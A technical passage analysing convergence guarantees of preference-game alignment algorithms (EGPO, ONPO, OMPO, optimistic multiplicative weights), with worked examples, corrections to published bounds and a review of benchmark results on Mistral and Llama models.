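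The number of responses, |Y|, enters the EGPO proof through one inequality, which limits how much a change of policy can alter the win rates. Zhou and colleagues use a norm of P in this inequality and bound it by |Y|. Hölder's inequality gives the same estimate with the largest entry of P in place of |Y|, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. The extra 1 in their condition leaves room for noise. With exact gradients, the larger step size is therefore safe for any reference policy. This agrees with a simulation by Cen and colleagues, in which their method converges geometrically on random 100 × 100 games with τ = 0.01 and η = 0.1. That step size is about twenty times what the EGPO condition would permit for a preference game of that size.

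### Geometric convergence to the regularized equilibrium

Suppose the gradients are exact, meaning that Pπ contains the true win rates and not estimates from sampled comparisons. Writing π*_β for the regularized equilibrium, the first theorem of Zhou and colleagues says that after T rounds

KL(π*_β‖π⁽ᵀ⁾) ≤ (1 − ηβ)^T · KL(π*_β‖π⁽⁰⁾).

The trial policies satisfy the same bound with an extra factor of 2, and the duality gap of the regularized game shrinks at the same geometric rate. Noise in the win rates does not change this rate, but it adds a floor to the error.

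With ten responses, a uniform starting policy and β = 0.1, the initial KL divergence is at most log 10 ≈ 2.3. Reducing the divergence to 0.01 takes about 1,150 rounds at the largest step the theorem permits, and 57 rounds at η = 1/(1 + β). Under the Nash-MD bound from the first section, the same accuracy takes about 80,000 rounds.

To prove the theorem, write π̃ for the trial policy and subtract the equilibrium equation from the full step:

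θ⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ − (1 − ηβ) θ⁽ᵗ⁾ − ηβ θ*_β = η P(π̃ − π*_β).

Now take the inner product of both sides with π̃ − π*_β. The right-hand side vanishes, because a difference of two policies has no advantage against itself. On the left, the logits can be replaced by log-probabilities, and the terms combine into KL divergences:

KL(π*_β‖π⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾) = (1 − ηβ) KL(π*_β‖π⁽ᵗ⁾) − (1 − ηβ) KL(π̃‖π⁽ᵗ⁾) − ηβ KL(π̃‖π*_β) + KL(π̃‖π⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾).

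This identity would immediately give the theorem if not for its last term, KL(π̃‖π⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾), which measures how far the trial policy is from the policy it was meant to predict. The two policies' logits differ only by ηP(π̃ − π⁽ᵗ⁾), so the prediction is nearly right when the trial step is short. By Hölder's and Pinsker's inequalities, KL(π̃‖π⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾) is at most (η/2) KL(π̃‖π⁽ᵗ⁾) for η ≤ 2. The second term on the right offsets this error whenever η/2 ≤ 1 − ηβ, leaving a contraction by a factor of 1 − ηβ.

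The same identity explains why plain self-play needs smaller steps. A plain step sets π̃ = π⁽ᵗ⁾, so the second term disappears and the last term becomes KL(π⁽ᵗ⁾‖π⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾), the full length of the step. Only the third term can offset it, and that term is proportional to β, so the step size must shrink with the penalty. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) cites a condition of this kind for magnetic mirror descent, which is the plain penalized step up to a rescaling of η. The method converges geometrically if η ≤ β/L², where L is the Lipschitz constant of the game.

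With η proportional to β, the contraction per round is of order β², so the number of rounds grows like 1/β². EGPO can keep η fixed as β falls, so its number of rounds grows like 1/β. This difference matters most when β is very small, as it must be to approach the original game.

### Rock-paper-scissors with a penalty

In the rock-paper-scissors example with β = 0.01, η = 0.8 and a uniform reference policy, the regularized equilibrium and the Nash policy are both uniform. Near that policy, with κ = η/√12 ≈ 0.231 as before, a plain penalized step multiplies a deviation by (1 − ηβ) + iκ, which has size 1.019. The factor without the penalty was 1.026, so the penalty slows the outward spiral but does not stop it. EGPO multiplies the deviation by (1 − ηβ) − κ² + iκ(1 − ηβ), which has size 0.966, so the deviation shrinks.

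A step of 0.8 is far above the cap of about 0.14 that Zhou and colleagues' theorem sets for three responses, although it is within the cap of Cen and colleagues. At the lower cap both methods converge:

| Step size η | Plain step: factor per round | EGPO: factor per round | Plain step: rounds to reach 1% | EGPO: rounds to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.019 | 0.966 | never | 134 |
| 0.14 | 0.9994 | 0.998 | about 8,000 | about 2,000 |

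The plain step contracts when η is below roughly 24β, which is 0.24 here. Its best step size, near 0.12, does hardly better than the second row. EGPO therefore helps mainly by making a large step size usable. At η = 0.8, it needs 268 gradients to shrink a deviation to a hundredth of its original size, while plain self-play needs roughly 7,700 at its best step size.

Most of this contraction comes from the look-ahead. Extragradient without any penalty had a factor of 0.974, while the penalty alone contributes 0.992. The theorem accounts only for the penalty, so its bound is loose here. It guarantees that the KL divergence falls by at least 0.8% per round, but the actual fall is about 6.6%. A bound that holds for every game cannot be stronger, because some games have hardly any rotation for the look-ahead to correct.

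### The tabular simulations

Zhou and colleagues tested EGPO on random games with ten responses. They drew each preference probability uniformly between 0 and 1 and the reference logits from a standard normal distribution, then ran several algorithms with exact gradients and the same step size. EGPO's regularized duality gap falls in a straight line on a logarithmic scale, as the theorem predicts. This holds even at β = 0.1 and η = 0.1, where the step size is about twice the maximum the theorem allows.

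Nash-MD also converges geometrically at first but stalls at a larger error. Zhou and colleagues take this to confirm the Nash-MD bound, which has an error floor when the step size is constant. They may have raised this floor by giving the reference policy a weight of 0.125 in the mixture, whereas the weight in the theory is ηβ, which is at most 0.01 in these runs.

EGPO's lead over the other algorithms was largest at β = 0.01. At larger β, plain mirror descent did about as well, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the trial policy being almost the same as the next policy. They call β = 0.01 the hardest case because it is closest to the original game, but their appendix also reports runs at the smaller value β = 0.001.

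The step sizes offer another explanation. For small steps in rock-paper-scissors, a deviation decays at a rate of about ηβ − η²/24 per round under the plain step and ηβ + η²/24 under EGPO. The relative advantage of looking ahead therefore depends on η/β, which differs between the runs:

| β | η | η/β | EGPO's faster decay per round in rock-paper-scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 9% |
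| 0.01 | 0.02 | 2 | 18% |
| 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.2 | 2% |

This would put the largest lead at β = 0.01, where Zhou and colleagues saw it. Play may rotate faster or slower in random games with ten responses than in rock-paper-scissors, so the percentages are only a rough guide. But an advantage of 18% per round does not make up for computing a second gradient. At step sizes this small, plain self-play may well need less computation overall. A fairer test would use the best step size for each algorithm.

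The simulations also leave the original game untested, because they measure only the regularized gap.

### Making the penalty small

In zero-sum games generally, as *The Harder Path* (2026) notes, the regularized equilibrium has a gap in the original game that is at most proportional to the penalty. Zhou and colleagues' second theorem turns this into a recipe for making the bias as small as one likes. Let the reference and the starting policy both be uniform, and choose a target gap ε. Set

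β = ε / (4 log|Y|)

and run EGPO with exact gradients. After a number of rounds of order 1/(ηε), ignoring logarithms, the final policy has a duality gap of at most ε in the original game.

Every policy's KL divergence from uniform is at most log|Y|, so the penalties change the payoff of any pair of policies by at most β log|Y|. The original gap therefore exceeds the regularized gap by at most 2β log|Y|, which equals ε/2 for this choice of β. The first theorem brings the regularized gap below ε/2, so the original gap is below ε.

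For 1,000 responses and ε = 0.05, log|Y| is about 6.9 and β is about 0.0018. Easy games don't need a β as small as the recipe gives. In the two-response example the recipe gives β = 0.018, and the regularized equilibrium has a gap below 0.001, far below the target of 0.05.

However, the logarithm is needed in harder games. Suppose one response beats each of 999 others 51% of the time, and the others are all equally good. At β = 0.0018, the regularized equilibrium gives the best response a probability of only 20%, because the penalty pulls towards the uniform policy, which gives the others 99.9% of the probability. The gap is 0.016, about two thirds of the proof's bound on the bias.

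The recipe fixes β before the run, so the policy still converges to a regularized equilibrium, and its gap stops improving there. A smaller target gap requires a smaller β. Cen and colleagues suggest lowering the penalty in stages during the run but do not analyze such a schedule.

### How much the 1/ε rate leaves out

In their comparison of algorithms, Zhou and colleagues give the second theorem's rate as 1/ε up to logarithms. Chen and colleagues list the same rate, alongside 1/ε² for the method in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*. Both omit the factor 1/η, which the theorem's step-size condition makes larger than 2|Y|.

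The effect is easy to calculate. Because no entry of the matrix with 1/2 subtracted exceeds 1/2, moving a policy by a distance d in ‖·‖₁ changes its duality gap by at most d. Pinsker's inequality then gives

DualGap(π) ≤ 2β log|Y| + √(2 KL(π*_β‖π)).

With 1,000 responses and ε = 0.05, the bound in the first theorem falls to at most 0.05 after about 11 million rounds at Zhou and colleagues' step size, and after about 5,500 rounds at η = 1/(1 + β).

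For a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible responses of ten tokens, and the theorem would require about 10⁵⁰ rounds. The larger step size reduces this to about 105,000, because the number of rounds then depends on the number of responses only through its logarithm. The 1/ε rate is therefore a fair description of the method, but it relies on the step-size condition of Cen and colleagues. Even then, log|Y| is proportional to response length, so responses ten times as long need a tenth of the penalty and at least ten times as many rounds.

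The same inequality also gives Nash-MD a guarantee in the original game, which Zhou and colleagues considered unclear. The guarantee is weak because its bound on the number of rounds grows like 1/ε⁴ and comes to nearly 8 billion in the example with 1,000 responses.

Two assumptions of the second theorem are harder to repair. The first is that the reference policy is uniform. A policy that is uniform over token sequences produces gibberish, and nobody starts preference training from one. The proof extends to other references if we replace log|Y| with the largest value of log(1/π_ref(y)). This maximum is smallest for the uniform policy and can be enormous for a trained model, because a trained model makes most strings extremely unlikely. Using this maximum is too pessimistic, because only responses that could beat the final policy matter in the bias bound from the first section.

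With a tiny β, we also lose the accuracy and safety benefits that Munos and colleagues expected from a reference. At β = 0.0018, if one response wins one percentage point more often than another, its odds against the other are about 250 times what they are under the reference. The penalty then helps the algorithm converge but hardly restrains the policy.

The other assumption is that gradients are exact. Computing Pπ exactly requires knowing the win rate of every possible response. When win rates are estimated from sampled comparisons, a small β can increase the number of comparisons needed, which the count of rounds does not measure. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li et al., 2026) constructs a game in which INPO, the sampled version of plain regularized self-play, needs a number of comparisons exponential in 1/β. With fewer than roughly e^(1/(4β))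 comparisons, the regularized gap very likely stays above a constant throughout the run. That threshold is about 12 at β = 0.1 and about 10⁶⁰ at β = 0.0018.

INPO has a coverage problem in this example because it collects comparisons only on responses that its own policies tend to generate, and the informative responses are too rare to appear in the samples. The result concerns INPO on a worst-case game, so it does not show that EGPO would fail in the same way. But a look-ahead step computed from the same samples would not supply the missing responses either.

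### Moving the reference

Another way to remove the bias is to keep β moderate and update the reference policy. *COMAL* (2024) solves the regularized game, makes the solution the new reference, and repeats. This is the proximal point method from the previous section with η = 1/β, and the final policy converges to a Nash policy of the original game. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* also updates its reference during training, but sources disagree about how fast it converges in the original game. Zhou and colleagues describe its convergence as asymptotic, with no bound on the number of rounds, while Chen and colleagues report the 1/ε² rate for it.

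In the two-response example, each solution at β = 0.1 raises the logit of *a* over *b* by 1. After the reference has been moved five times, the policy plays *a* with probability 0.993 and the gap is 0.001, the same result as solving the game once at β = 0.02. In rock-paper-scissors, each exact solution at β = 0.1 shrinks a small deviation to about a third of its size.

How much computation this saves depends on the inner solver. EGPO's rounds grow like 1/β, so five solutions at β = 0.1 take about as many rounds as one at β = 0.02. With a plain solver, whose rounds grow like 1/β², they take about a fifth as many. *COMAL* uses INPO as its practical solver, so moving the reference may help it considerably, though any error in an inner solution carries over to the next reference.

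Experiments outside language modelling suggest that performance is less sensitive to β when the reference moves. *NashPG* (2025) compares three algorithms on Kuhn and Leduc poker, which are small enough to measure exactly how much the best opponent could win. For all three, the final policy is worst when the penalty is very weak or very strong. When it is weak, gradient noise dominates. A strong penalty pulls magnetic mirror descent, whose reference is fixed, away from the Nash equilibrium, but mainly slows NashPG and R-NaD, which update theirs.

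Developers who want the final policy to stay near a trusted model may prefer to keep the bias. Tiapkin and colleagues keep the penalty for leaving the original model and add a second, moving reference, the policy from the previous outer round, to stabilize training. Their algorithm therefore converges to the regularized equilibrium for the chosen β. The moving reference also removes a condition on β that their simpler self-play method needs for its convergence guarantee.

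## Optimistic mirror descent that reuses the last round's comparisons

EGPO computes win rates against two policies in every round. For a language model, this means sampling two batches of responses and having a judge compare both. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Optimistic Nash Policy Optimization (ONPO), which needs only one batch because its look-ahead step reuses comparisons that the judge has already made. ONPO comes from the group behind INPO, but unlike INPO it has no KL penalty in the game, so it aims at the Nash policy of the original game.

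### Two policies and one batch

ONPO applies the optimistic update to a language model. It keeps two copies of the model: a base policy π⁽ᵗ⁾, and a trial policy π̂⁽ᵗ⁾ that generates the responses. In logits, round t consists of two steps:

θ⁽ᵗ⁾ = θ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ + η P π̂⁽ᵗ⁾

θ̂⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = θ⁽ᵗ⁾ + η P π̂⁽ᵗ⁾

Both steps use the win rates against the current trial policy, which serve as the forecast in the second step. Zhang and colleagues argue that the forecast should be accurate because the KL term in each update keeps successive policies close.

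The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Set both policies to the supervised fine-tuned model.
2. Sample pairs of responses from the trial policy.
3. Ask the judge which response in each pair is better, and store the winners and losers as the data set D_t.
4. Fit the new base policy to D_t, measuring changes from the old base policy.
5. Fit the next trial policy to the same D_t, measuring changes from the new base policy.
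6. Return to step 2, and output the last trial policy at the end.

Steps 4 and 5 minimize the same loss on the same data and differ only in their starting point. If both fits are exact, each adds ηr_t to the logits, where r_t = Pπ̂⁽ᵗ⁾ are the win rates for batch t. After three batches, the trial policy has logits θ_start + η(r₁ + r₂ + 2r₃), while plain self-play would have θ_start + η(r₁ + r₂ + r₃). In a short run where the win rates hardly change, looking ahead amounts to one extra step on the last batch.

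### A loss that needs only binary comparisons

The updates above require each response's win rate against the trial policy. Zhang and colleagues calculate that estimating a single response's win rate to within 0.1 takes more than 100 queries to the judge. ONPO avoids this estimation by using a loss adapted from INPO.

Let ρ be the policy from which a fit measures changes. The exact update multiplies ρ(y) by exp(η r_t(y)) and then renormalizes. The normalizing factor is the same for every response, so it cancels when we compare two of them. Define

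g(π; y, y′) = log(π(y)/π(y′)) − log(ρ(y)/ρ(y′)).

The exact update satisfies g = η(r_t(y) − r_t(y′)) for every pair. It therefore minimizes the average of

(g(π; y, y′) − η(r_t(y) − r_t(y′)))²

over pairs drawn from the trial policy. This loss still contains win rates, but ONPO replaces it with the average of

(g(π; y_w, y_l) − η/2)²,

where y_w is the response that the judge preferred and y_l the other one.

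The two losses differ only by a term that does not depend on π. Let z be 1 if the judge prefers y and −1 otherwise. Swapping the responses flips the sign of g, so the second loss expands to g² − ηzg + η²/4. The average of z for a given pair is 2P(y ≻ y′) − 1. Since y′ is drawn from the trial policy, averaging over y′ turns P(y ≻ y′) into y's win rate against that policy, and the terms in g then match those in the first loss. One comparison therefore gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of a win rate, provided both responses come from the policy whose win rates the update needs.

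Zhang and colleagues do not meet this condition in their experiments. They sample eight responses per prompt, compare them pairwise in a tournament, and train only on the winner and the loser. This gives a clearer training signal, but the pairs are no longer random draws. Suppose judges prefer response *a* to response *b* 60% of the time. With random comparisons, the target for g averages η/2 · (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.1η, which is correct. If a tournament always declares *a* the winner, the target is 0.5η, five times too large.

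### Why the mixture converges at rate 1/T

The regret of a run against a fixed policy π is the sum of ⟨π − π̂⁽ᵗ⁾, r_t⟩ over all T rounds. Every policy wins half the time against itself, so dividing this sum by T gives the margin by which π beats the uniform mixture of the trial policies. The mixture's duality gap is therefore 2/T times the largest regret. If the regret stays bounded as T grows, the gap shrinks like 1/T.

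*Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games* (2015) identifies the kind of regret bound that makes this possible, and calls it "regret bounded by variation in utilities", or RVU. For ONPO the bound is

regret ≤ D/η + η Σ ‖r_t − r_{t−1}‖∞² − (1/(4η)) Σ ‖π̂⁽ᵗ⁾ − π̂⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾‖₁².

Here D is the largest KL divergence of any policy from the starting policy, ‖·‖∞ is the largest absolute entry, and the last sum starts in round 2. The first term reflects how far the starting policy may be from the best policy. The second adds up the forecast errors. The third is negative, and its size grows with how far the trial policy moves. *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* (2022) quotes the same constants for optimistic follow-the-regularized-leader, which makes the same updates as ONPO for softmax policies.

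In self-play, the win rates change only because the policy changes. No entry of r_t can change by more than ‖π̂⁽ᵗ⁾ − π̂⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾‖₁ from the previous round, so for η ≤ 1/2 each forecast error after the first round is no larger than that round's movement term. The sum of the movement terms therefore cancels the sum of these errors, and what remains does not grow with T.

Plain mirror descent lacks this property. The second term of its bound is a sum of ‖r_t‖∞², which grows every round even if the win rates never change. The best compromise is a step size of √(D/T), which gives the mixture a gap of at most 4√D/√T.

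In a general zero-sum game, one player's payoffs change because the other player moves, so the terms cancel only in the sum of both players' regrets. *Adaptivity and Universality* (2025) bounds that sum for games with a payoff matrix. A preference game is simpler because it is symmetric and both players follow the same sequence of policies. Their regrets are therefore equal, and a bound on the sum also bounds each player's regret. Outside zero-sum games, the individual bound took much longer to find. Ha (2026), in *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, describes how it improved from order T^(1/4) in 2015 to log T, and proves that it need not grow with T at all if the step size is small enough. The required step size depends on the number of players and actions, but Ha's proof doesn't specify how.

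### The constant in the theorem

The ONPO theorem sets η to the smaller of 1/2 and √D and bounds the mixture's duality gap by 4√D/T. The 1/T rate is right, but the factor 4√D is wrong when D is large.

After the cancellation, the regret bound still contains D/η. It also contains the forecast error of the first round, which has no movement term to offset it. We can take the forecast before the first round to be 1/2 for every response, since that leaves the policy unchanged, and this error then contributes at most η/4. For D above 1/4 the theorem's step size is 1/2, so the proof gives

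DualGap ≤ (4D + 1/4)/T.

Even without the extra 1/4, this implies the printed bound only when D ≤ 1. A uniform starting policy has D = log|Y|, which exceeds 1 with three or more responses.

A simple game shows that the theorem itself is false, not just its proof. Suppose one response beats each of 999 others every time, and the others are all equally good. Starting from the uniform policy with η = 1/2, ONPO raises the best response's logit relative to the others by 1/4 per round. After 1,000 rounds, the mixture has a duality gap of 0.027, which exceeds the printed bound of 0.011 and is just below the corrected bound of 0.028. Zhang and colleagues restate the theorem unchanged in the NeurIPS 2025 conference version.

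ONPO still has a better bound than plain self-play after the correction. With 1,000 responses and a uniform start, the bounds guarantee a gap of 0.01 after about 2,800 rounds for ONPO and 1.1 million for plain self-play. The correction matters more for long responses because the bound grows with D rather than its square root. For the 500-token texts in the earlier example, D is about 5,800 from a uniform start, so the corrected bound is 76 times the printed one. Starting from a trained model makes D even larger.

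Neither bound is informative for the number of rounds people run in practice. A duality gap can never exceed 1, and with 1,000 responses the ONPO bound first drops below 1 after 28 rounds. Zhang and colleagues train for three rounds in one experiment and five in the other.

### Why a penalty breaks the cancellation

Zhang and colleagues object to running the same algorithm in the regularized game because the penalty then enters the payoffs, so the forecast error includes the change in log π̂⁽ᵗ⁾(y) as well as the change in win rates. The negative movement term cannot cancel the change in log-probability. For example, if a response's probability falls from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ and the lost probability spreads over the other responses, the policy moves by only about 0.002 in ‖·‖₁, but the log-probability changes by 6.9.

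The objection is correct for this proof, but it does not show that optimism and penalties are incompatible. The problem arises because the algorithm forecasts the penalty's gradient along with the win rates. EGPO forecasts only the win rates, so the log-ratio is not part of its forecast error.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that ONPO does not need a penalty because its updates already keep the policy close to where it was. This is true of a single round, but small steps can add up to a large change over many rounds. In the example with 1,000 responses, the policy goes from playing the best response 0.1% of the time to playing it almost always within about 50 rounds. A run of three rounds may well stay near its starting model, but only because of the number of rounds and the size of the steps. A penalty gives more control to a developer who wants to use the reference to guard against errors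 in the judge.

### The policy that the algorithm returns

The 1/T guarantee applies to the uniform mixture, but ONPO outputs the last trial policy. The February 2025 preprint has no theorem about that policy. In the NeurIPS version, Zhang and colleagues add a geometric rate for the last iterate when the Nash policy is unique and η ≤ 1/8. They also point out that with about three rounds, one could deploy the mixture instead.

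The last policy is sometimes a better choice than the mixture. In the game with one dominant response, ONPO's last policy has a gap of about 10⁻⁸ after 100 rounds, while the mixture still has a gap of 0.27 because it includes the early policies that rarely played the best response.

### Results on language models

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and a supervised fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B. During training, a pairwise preference model built on Llama-3-8B compared the models' responses. They tested ONPO against INPO and two other methods that repeatedly collect new comparisons: iterative DPO, which assumes the Bradley–Terry model, and SPPO, a self-play method that estimates each response's win rate.

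The evaluation used three benchmarks with GPT-4 models as judges. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 instructions and Arena-Hard has 500, and both measure how often a model's answers beat a fixed baseline model's. The AlpacaEval figure corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. MT-Bench rates answers to 80 multi-turn questions from 1 to 10.

| Base model | Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench |
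|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Iterative DPO | 32.0 | 22.2 | 7.35 |
| Mistral-7B | SPPO | 33.1 | 24.5 | 7.51 |
| Mistral-7B | INPO | 35.3 | 25.3 | 7.46 |
| Mistral-7B | ONPO | 42.8 | 29.7 | 7.68 |
| Llama-3-8B | Iterative DPO | 28.3 | 31.9 | 8.34 |
| Llama-3-8B | SPPO | 38.5 | 32.9 | 8.23 |
| Llama-3-8B | INPO | 44.2 | 37.0 | 8.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | ONPO | 48.6 | 36.4 | 8.40 |

ONPO scores best in five of the six comparisons. The exception is Arena-Hard with Llama, where INPO leads by 0.6 points. The preprint reports no error bars or repeated runs with different random seeds, so it is hard to tell how much of these differences is noise. It also does not report training compute.

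If each Arena-Hard question were an independent win or loss, a score near 36% would have a standard error of about 2 points, so INPO's lead there is weak evidence that it is better. In the original INPO paper, Zhang and colleagues also started from a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and reported 42.6% on AlpacaEval and 37.8% on Arena-Hard, so the method's scores differ by roughly a point between papers. ONPO's 7.5-point lead on AlpacaEval with Mistral is much larger than that difference, but its 4.4-point lead with Llama is less certain.

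These benchmarks test a model against one fixed opponent, so they don't measure the duality gap, which depends on the strongest opponent available. They also use a different judge from the one that defined the game during training. A policy could beat GPT-4's baseline answers more often and still be further from the Nash policy, so the scores are evidence that ONPO trains good models but only weak evidence that it finds equilibria faster. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe the results as consistent with their theory.

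The comparison with INPO also changes several things at once. INPO has a KL penalty and no forecast, and it makes one fit per round where ONPO makes two. ONPO's extra step on the last batch may account for part of the gain. Zhang and colleagues varied η from about 67 to 200 with Mistral, and ONPO beat the best baseline score throughout. This makes it less likely that step size alone explains the gain, but a version of ONPO without the forecast would have tested the forecast's effect more directly.

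The main experiments use η = 100, far above the η ≤ 1/2 that the theorem requires, so the cancellation argument no longer applies. At η = 100, the loss is minimized when the log-odds of the winner over the loser have risen by 50. For a response of 500 tokens, this is only 0.1 per token, which a network could plausibly learn.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether training damaged the Mistral model's other abilities. The model trained with ONPO averaged 55.4 on six academic benchmarks, compared with 54.6 for the original model, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.5 to 47.8.

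### Conversations with several turns

In a conversation, an early answer affects what the user asks next, and a game over single responses does not capture this effect. Zhang and colleagues sketch an extension of ONPO to this setting but do not implement it. *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games* (Wu, Viano and colleagues, 2025) analyzes and tests Optimistic Multi-step Preference Optimization (OMPO), an optimistic method for conversations of H turns. The two players start from the same prompt and hold separate conversations. After every turn, the judge compares the conversations so far, and each player tries to maximize its total win rate over all turns.

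The payoff in this game is not linear in a policy's probabilities, because changing the first answer also changes the histories that later answers start from. Wu and colleagues therefore use the occupancy measure d, the probability that the policy reaches history s in turn h and then gives answer a. Once the initial prompt is fixed, the payoff is linear in each player's occupancy measure, so the game again has a payoff matrix. Each player also needs to know only its own conversation, whereas standard methods for such games assume that both players see the same state.

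The update is the single-line form of the optimistic method:

d⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = argmax_d η⟨d, 2r_t − r_{t−1}⟩ − Div(d, d⁽ᵗ⁾).

Here r_t contains the win rates against the current policy's conversations, Div is a divergence that serves the same purpose as KL, and d ranges over the occupancy measures that some policy can produce. As in a single-turn game, one model can represent both players.

Wu and colleagues prove that OMPO reaches an ε-approximate equilibrium after at most

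10 H log(1/d_min)/(ηε)

updates, where d_min is the smallest entry of the starting policy's occupancy measure. Their plain version, MPO, needs a number of updates proportional to H⁴/ε². The proof relies on the same cancellation as ONPO's. Its bound is linear in log(1/d_min), as the corrected ONPO bound is in D. The journal version, which Wu and colleagues published in 2026, states the same 1/ε rate.

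This rate also applies to an average, here of the occupancy measures, which has the same storage problem as the uniform mixture. The practical version of OMPO returns the last policy instead, which the theorem does not cover.

Unlike ONPO, which reuses old judgments, the practical version of OMPO reuses only old responses and needs new judgments. Its update needs the current responses' win rates against both the current and previous policies, so Wu and colleagues keep the five answers that the previous policy generated and have the judge compare them with the best and worst new answers. To save computation in the experiments on conversations, they also replace the value of all remaining turns with the win rate in the current turn.

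On ten random grid worlds small enough for exact computation, OMPO came very close to equilibrium within 100 updates, while MPO took 2,000. The difference was much smaller for language models. MT-Bench-101 is a set of multi-turn conversations, which GPT-4o mini rated from 1 to 10. After three rounds, a Mistral-7B model scored 6.78 on it with OMPO and 6.73 with MPO, up from 6.22 before training. On mathematics problems, a Qwen2-7B model averaged 72.8% accuracy with OMPO and 72.6% with MPO. OMPO and MPO differ mainly in the forecast, so comparing them tests optimism more directly than comparing ONPO with INPO. The results suggest that the forecast adds little over two or three rounds.

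## Convergence of the final policy without a penalty

ONPO's 1/T guarantee covers only a mixture of its policies. Chen and colleagues prove that in some games the last policy of optimistic multiplicative weights converges at a geometric rate to a Nash policy of the original game. Their theorem requires a Nash policy that gives every response positive probability, and most preference games don't have one.

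### A known update with a new analysis

In each round, optimistic multiplicative weights takes the same two steps as ONPO. For tabular softmax policies and exact fits, the two algorithms produce the same sequence, except that ONPO has no forecast in its first round.

The new result is therefore about the last iterate of a known update. It isn't quite the first such result, because ONPO already had a geometric last-iterate rate for games with a unique Nash policy. The comparison by Chen and colleagues omits that rate and lists only ONPO's guarantee for the average. Chen and colleagues drop the uniqueness condition, obtain far better constants, and replace ONPO's nested optimization, in which each update minimizes an inner loss, with single gradient steps.

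### What the theorem guarantees

Under the full-support assumption, some Nash policy gives every response positive probability. Then Aπ* = 0 for every Nash policy π*, where A is again the preference matrix with 1/2 subtracted from every entry. No entry of Aπ* can be positive because π* is Nash, and the average of the entries, weighted by the full-support policy's probabilities, is zero because both policies are Nash. These weights are all positive, so every entry must be zero.

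There may be many Nash policies, and the starting policy determines which one the run approaches. When Aπ* = 0, each round changes KL(π*‖π⁽ᵗ⁾) by the same amount for every Nash policy π*. The Nash policy closest to the starting policy in KL divergence therefore stays the closest, and the run converges to it. If the starting policy is uniform, this is the Nash policy with the highest entropy. Starting from a trained model instead gives the Nash policy nearest to that model, which keeps some of the benefit of a reference policy without the bias of a penalty.

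From here on, π* is this limit. The guarantee depends on three constants:

- L is the largest absolute entry of A. The theorem requires ηL < 1/2, and since L is at most 1/2, any η below 1 will do.
- ε is the smallest probability that π* gives to any response. It is at most 1/|Y|, where |Y| is the number of responses.
- C_P is the smallest value, over all policies π that are not Nash, of the largest absolute entry of Aπ divided by ‖π − p(π)‖₁. Here p(π) is the Nash policy closest to π. If C_P is small, a policy can be far from equilibrium while all responses do almost equally well against it, which gives the algorithm little information about where to move.

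In rock-paper-scissors, L = 1/2, ε = 1/3 and C_P = 3/8.

The theorem says that after a burn-in of T₀ rounds,

KL(π*‖π⁽ᵗ⁾) ≤ ε · exp(−c η² ε³ C_P² (t − T₀)),

where c depends only on ηL. Unless η is very small, the burn-in is at most of order

KL(π*‖π⁽⁰⁾)³ · (ηL)² |Y|² / ((1 − 4η²L²) C_P⁴ ε⁶).

The duality gap is at most √(2 KL(π*‖π⁽ᵗ⁾)), so it also shrinks geometrically after the burn-in.

An appendix relates C_P to the smallest positive singular value of A, but the proof applies two inequalities between norms in the wrong direction. As printed, the formula gives C_P ≈ 2.6 for rock-paper-scissors, although C_P can never exceed L. Correcting the inequalities replaces a factor of |Y| with 1/|Y|, so the printed formula gives a value that is too large by a factor of |Y|². The theorem still holds because it only needs C_P to be positive.

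### Why there is a burn-in

Let V be the variance of the win rates (Aπ)_y when y is drawn from the current policy. Under the full-support assumption, expanding the KL divergence to second order in η shows that plain self-play raises KL(π*‖π) by about η²V/2 per round, while the optimistic update lowers it by about the same amount. Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that, for small enough steps, the optimistic update lowers it by between η²V/20 and 5η²V/4 per round.

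The variance V is small near a Nash policy, as it should be, but it is also small near the boundary of the simplex. Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish two regimes during the burn-in.

In the first case, called the subgame case, some response has both a substantial probability and a win rate well away from one half. V is then large, and the divergence falls quickly.

In the marginal case, the policy has concentrated on a few responses that are nearly in equilibrium among themselves, but a rare response outside the group beats them. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors policy plays rock almost always, paper with probability 10⁻⁶, and scissors even less often. V is then about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, so the divergence hardly changes. Paper's logit still rises by η/2 per round relative to rock's. At η = 0.8, paper catches up with rock after about 35 rounds, and the policy starts to move.

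Chen and colleagues account for this hidden progress by tracking a second quantity, a rescaled inner product of log π − log π* with ηAπ. In the marginal case, this quantity falls each round by roughly η² times the square of the largest entry of Aπ, even though the divergence does not change. A suitable combination of this quantity and the divergence falls throughout the burn-in, which limits its length.

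The burn-in ends once the divergence drops below ε. From then on, every response has at least about 16% of its Nash probability, so the policy stays away from the boundary and the divergence shrinks geometrically.

### How loose the constants are

The earlier rate by Wei and colleagues (2021) depends exponentially on 1/ε. Even in a small game with ten responses, ε is about 0.1 when the Nash policy is close to uniform. Their rate then contains a factor of about 10⁻³⁰, compared with ε³ = 10⁻³ in the new rate. Their burn-in contains a factor of 10⁴⁰, compared with 10⁸ in the new bound.

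A factor of 10⁸ is still far too large to be useful. Since ε is at most 1/|Y|, the factor |Y|²/ε⁶ is at least |Y|⁸, or 10¹⁶ for 100 responses. Chen and colleagues say that neither the burn-in bound nor the rate is tight.

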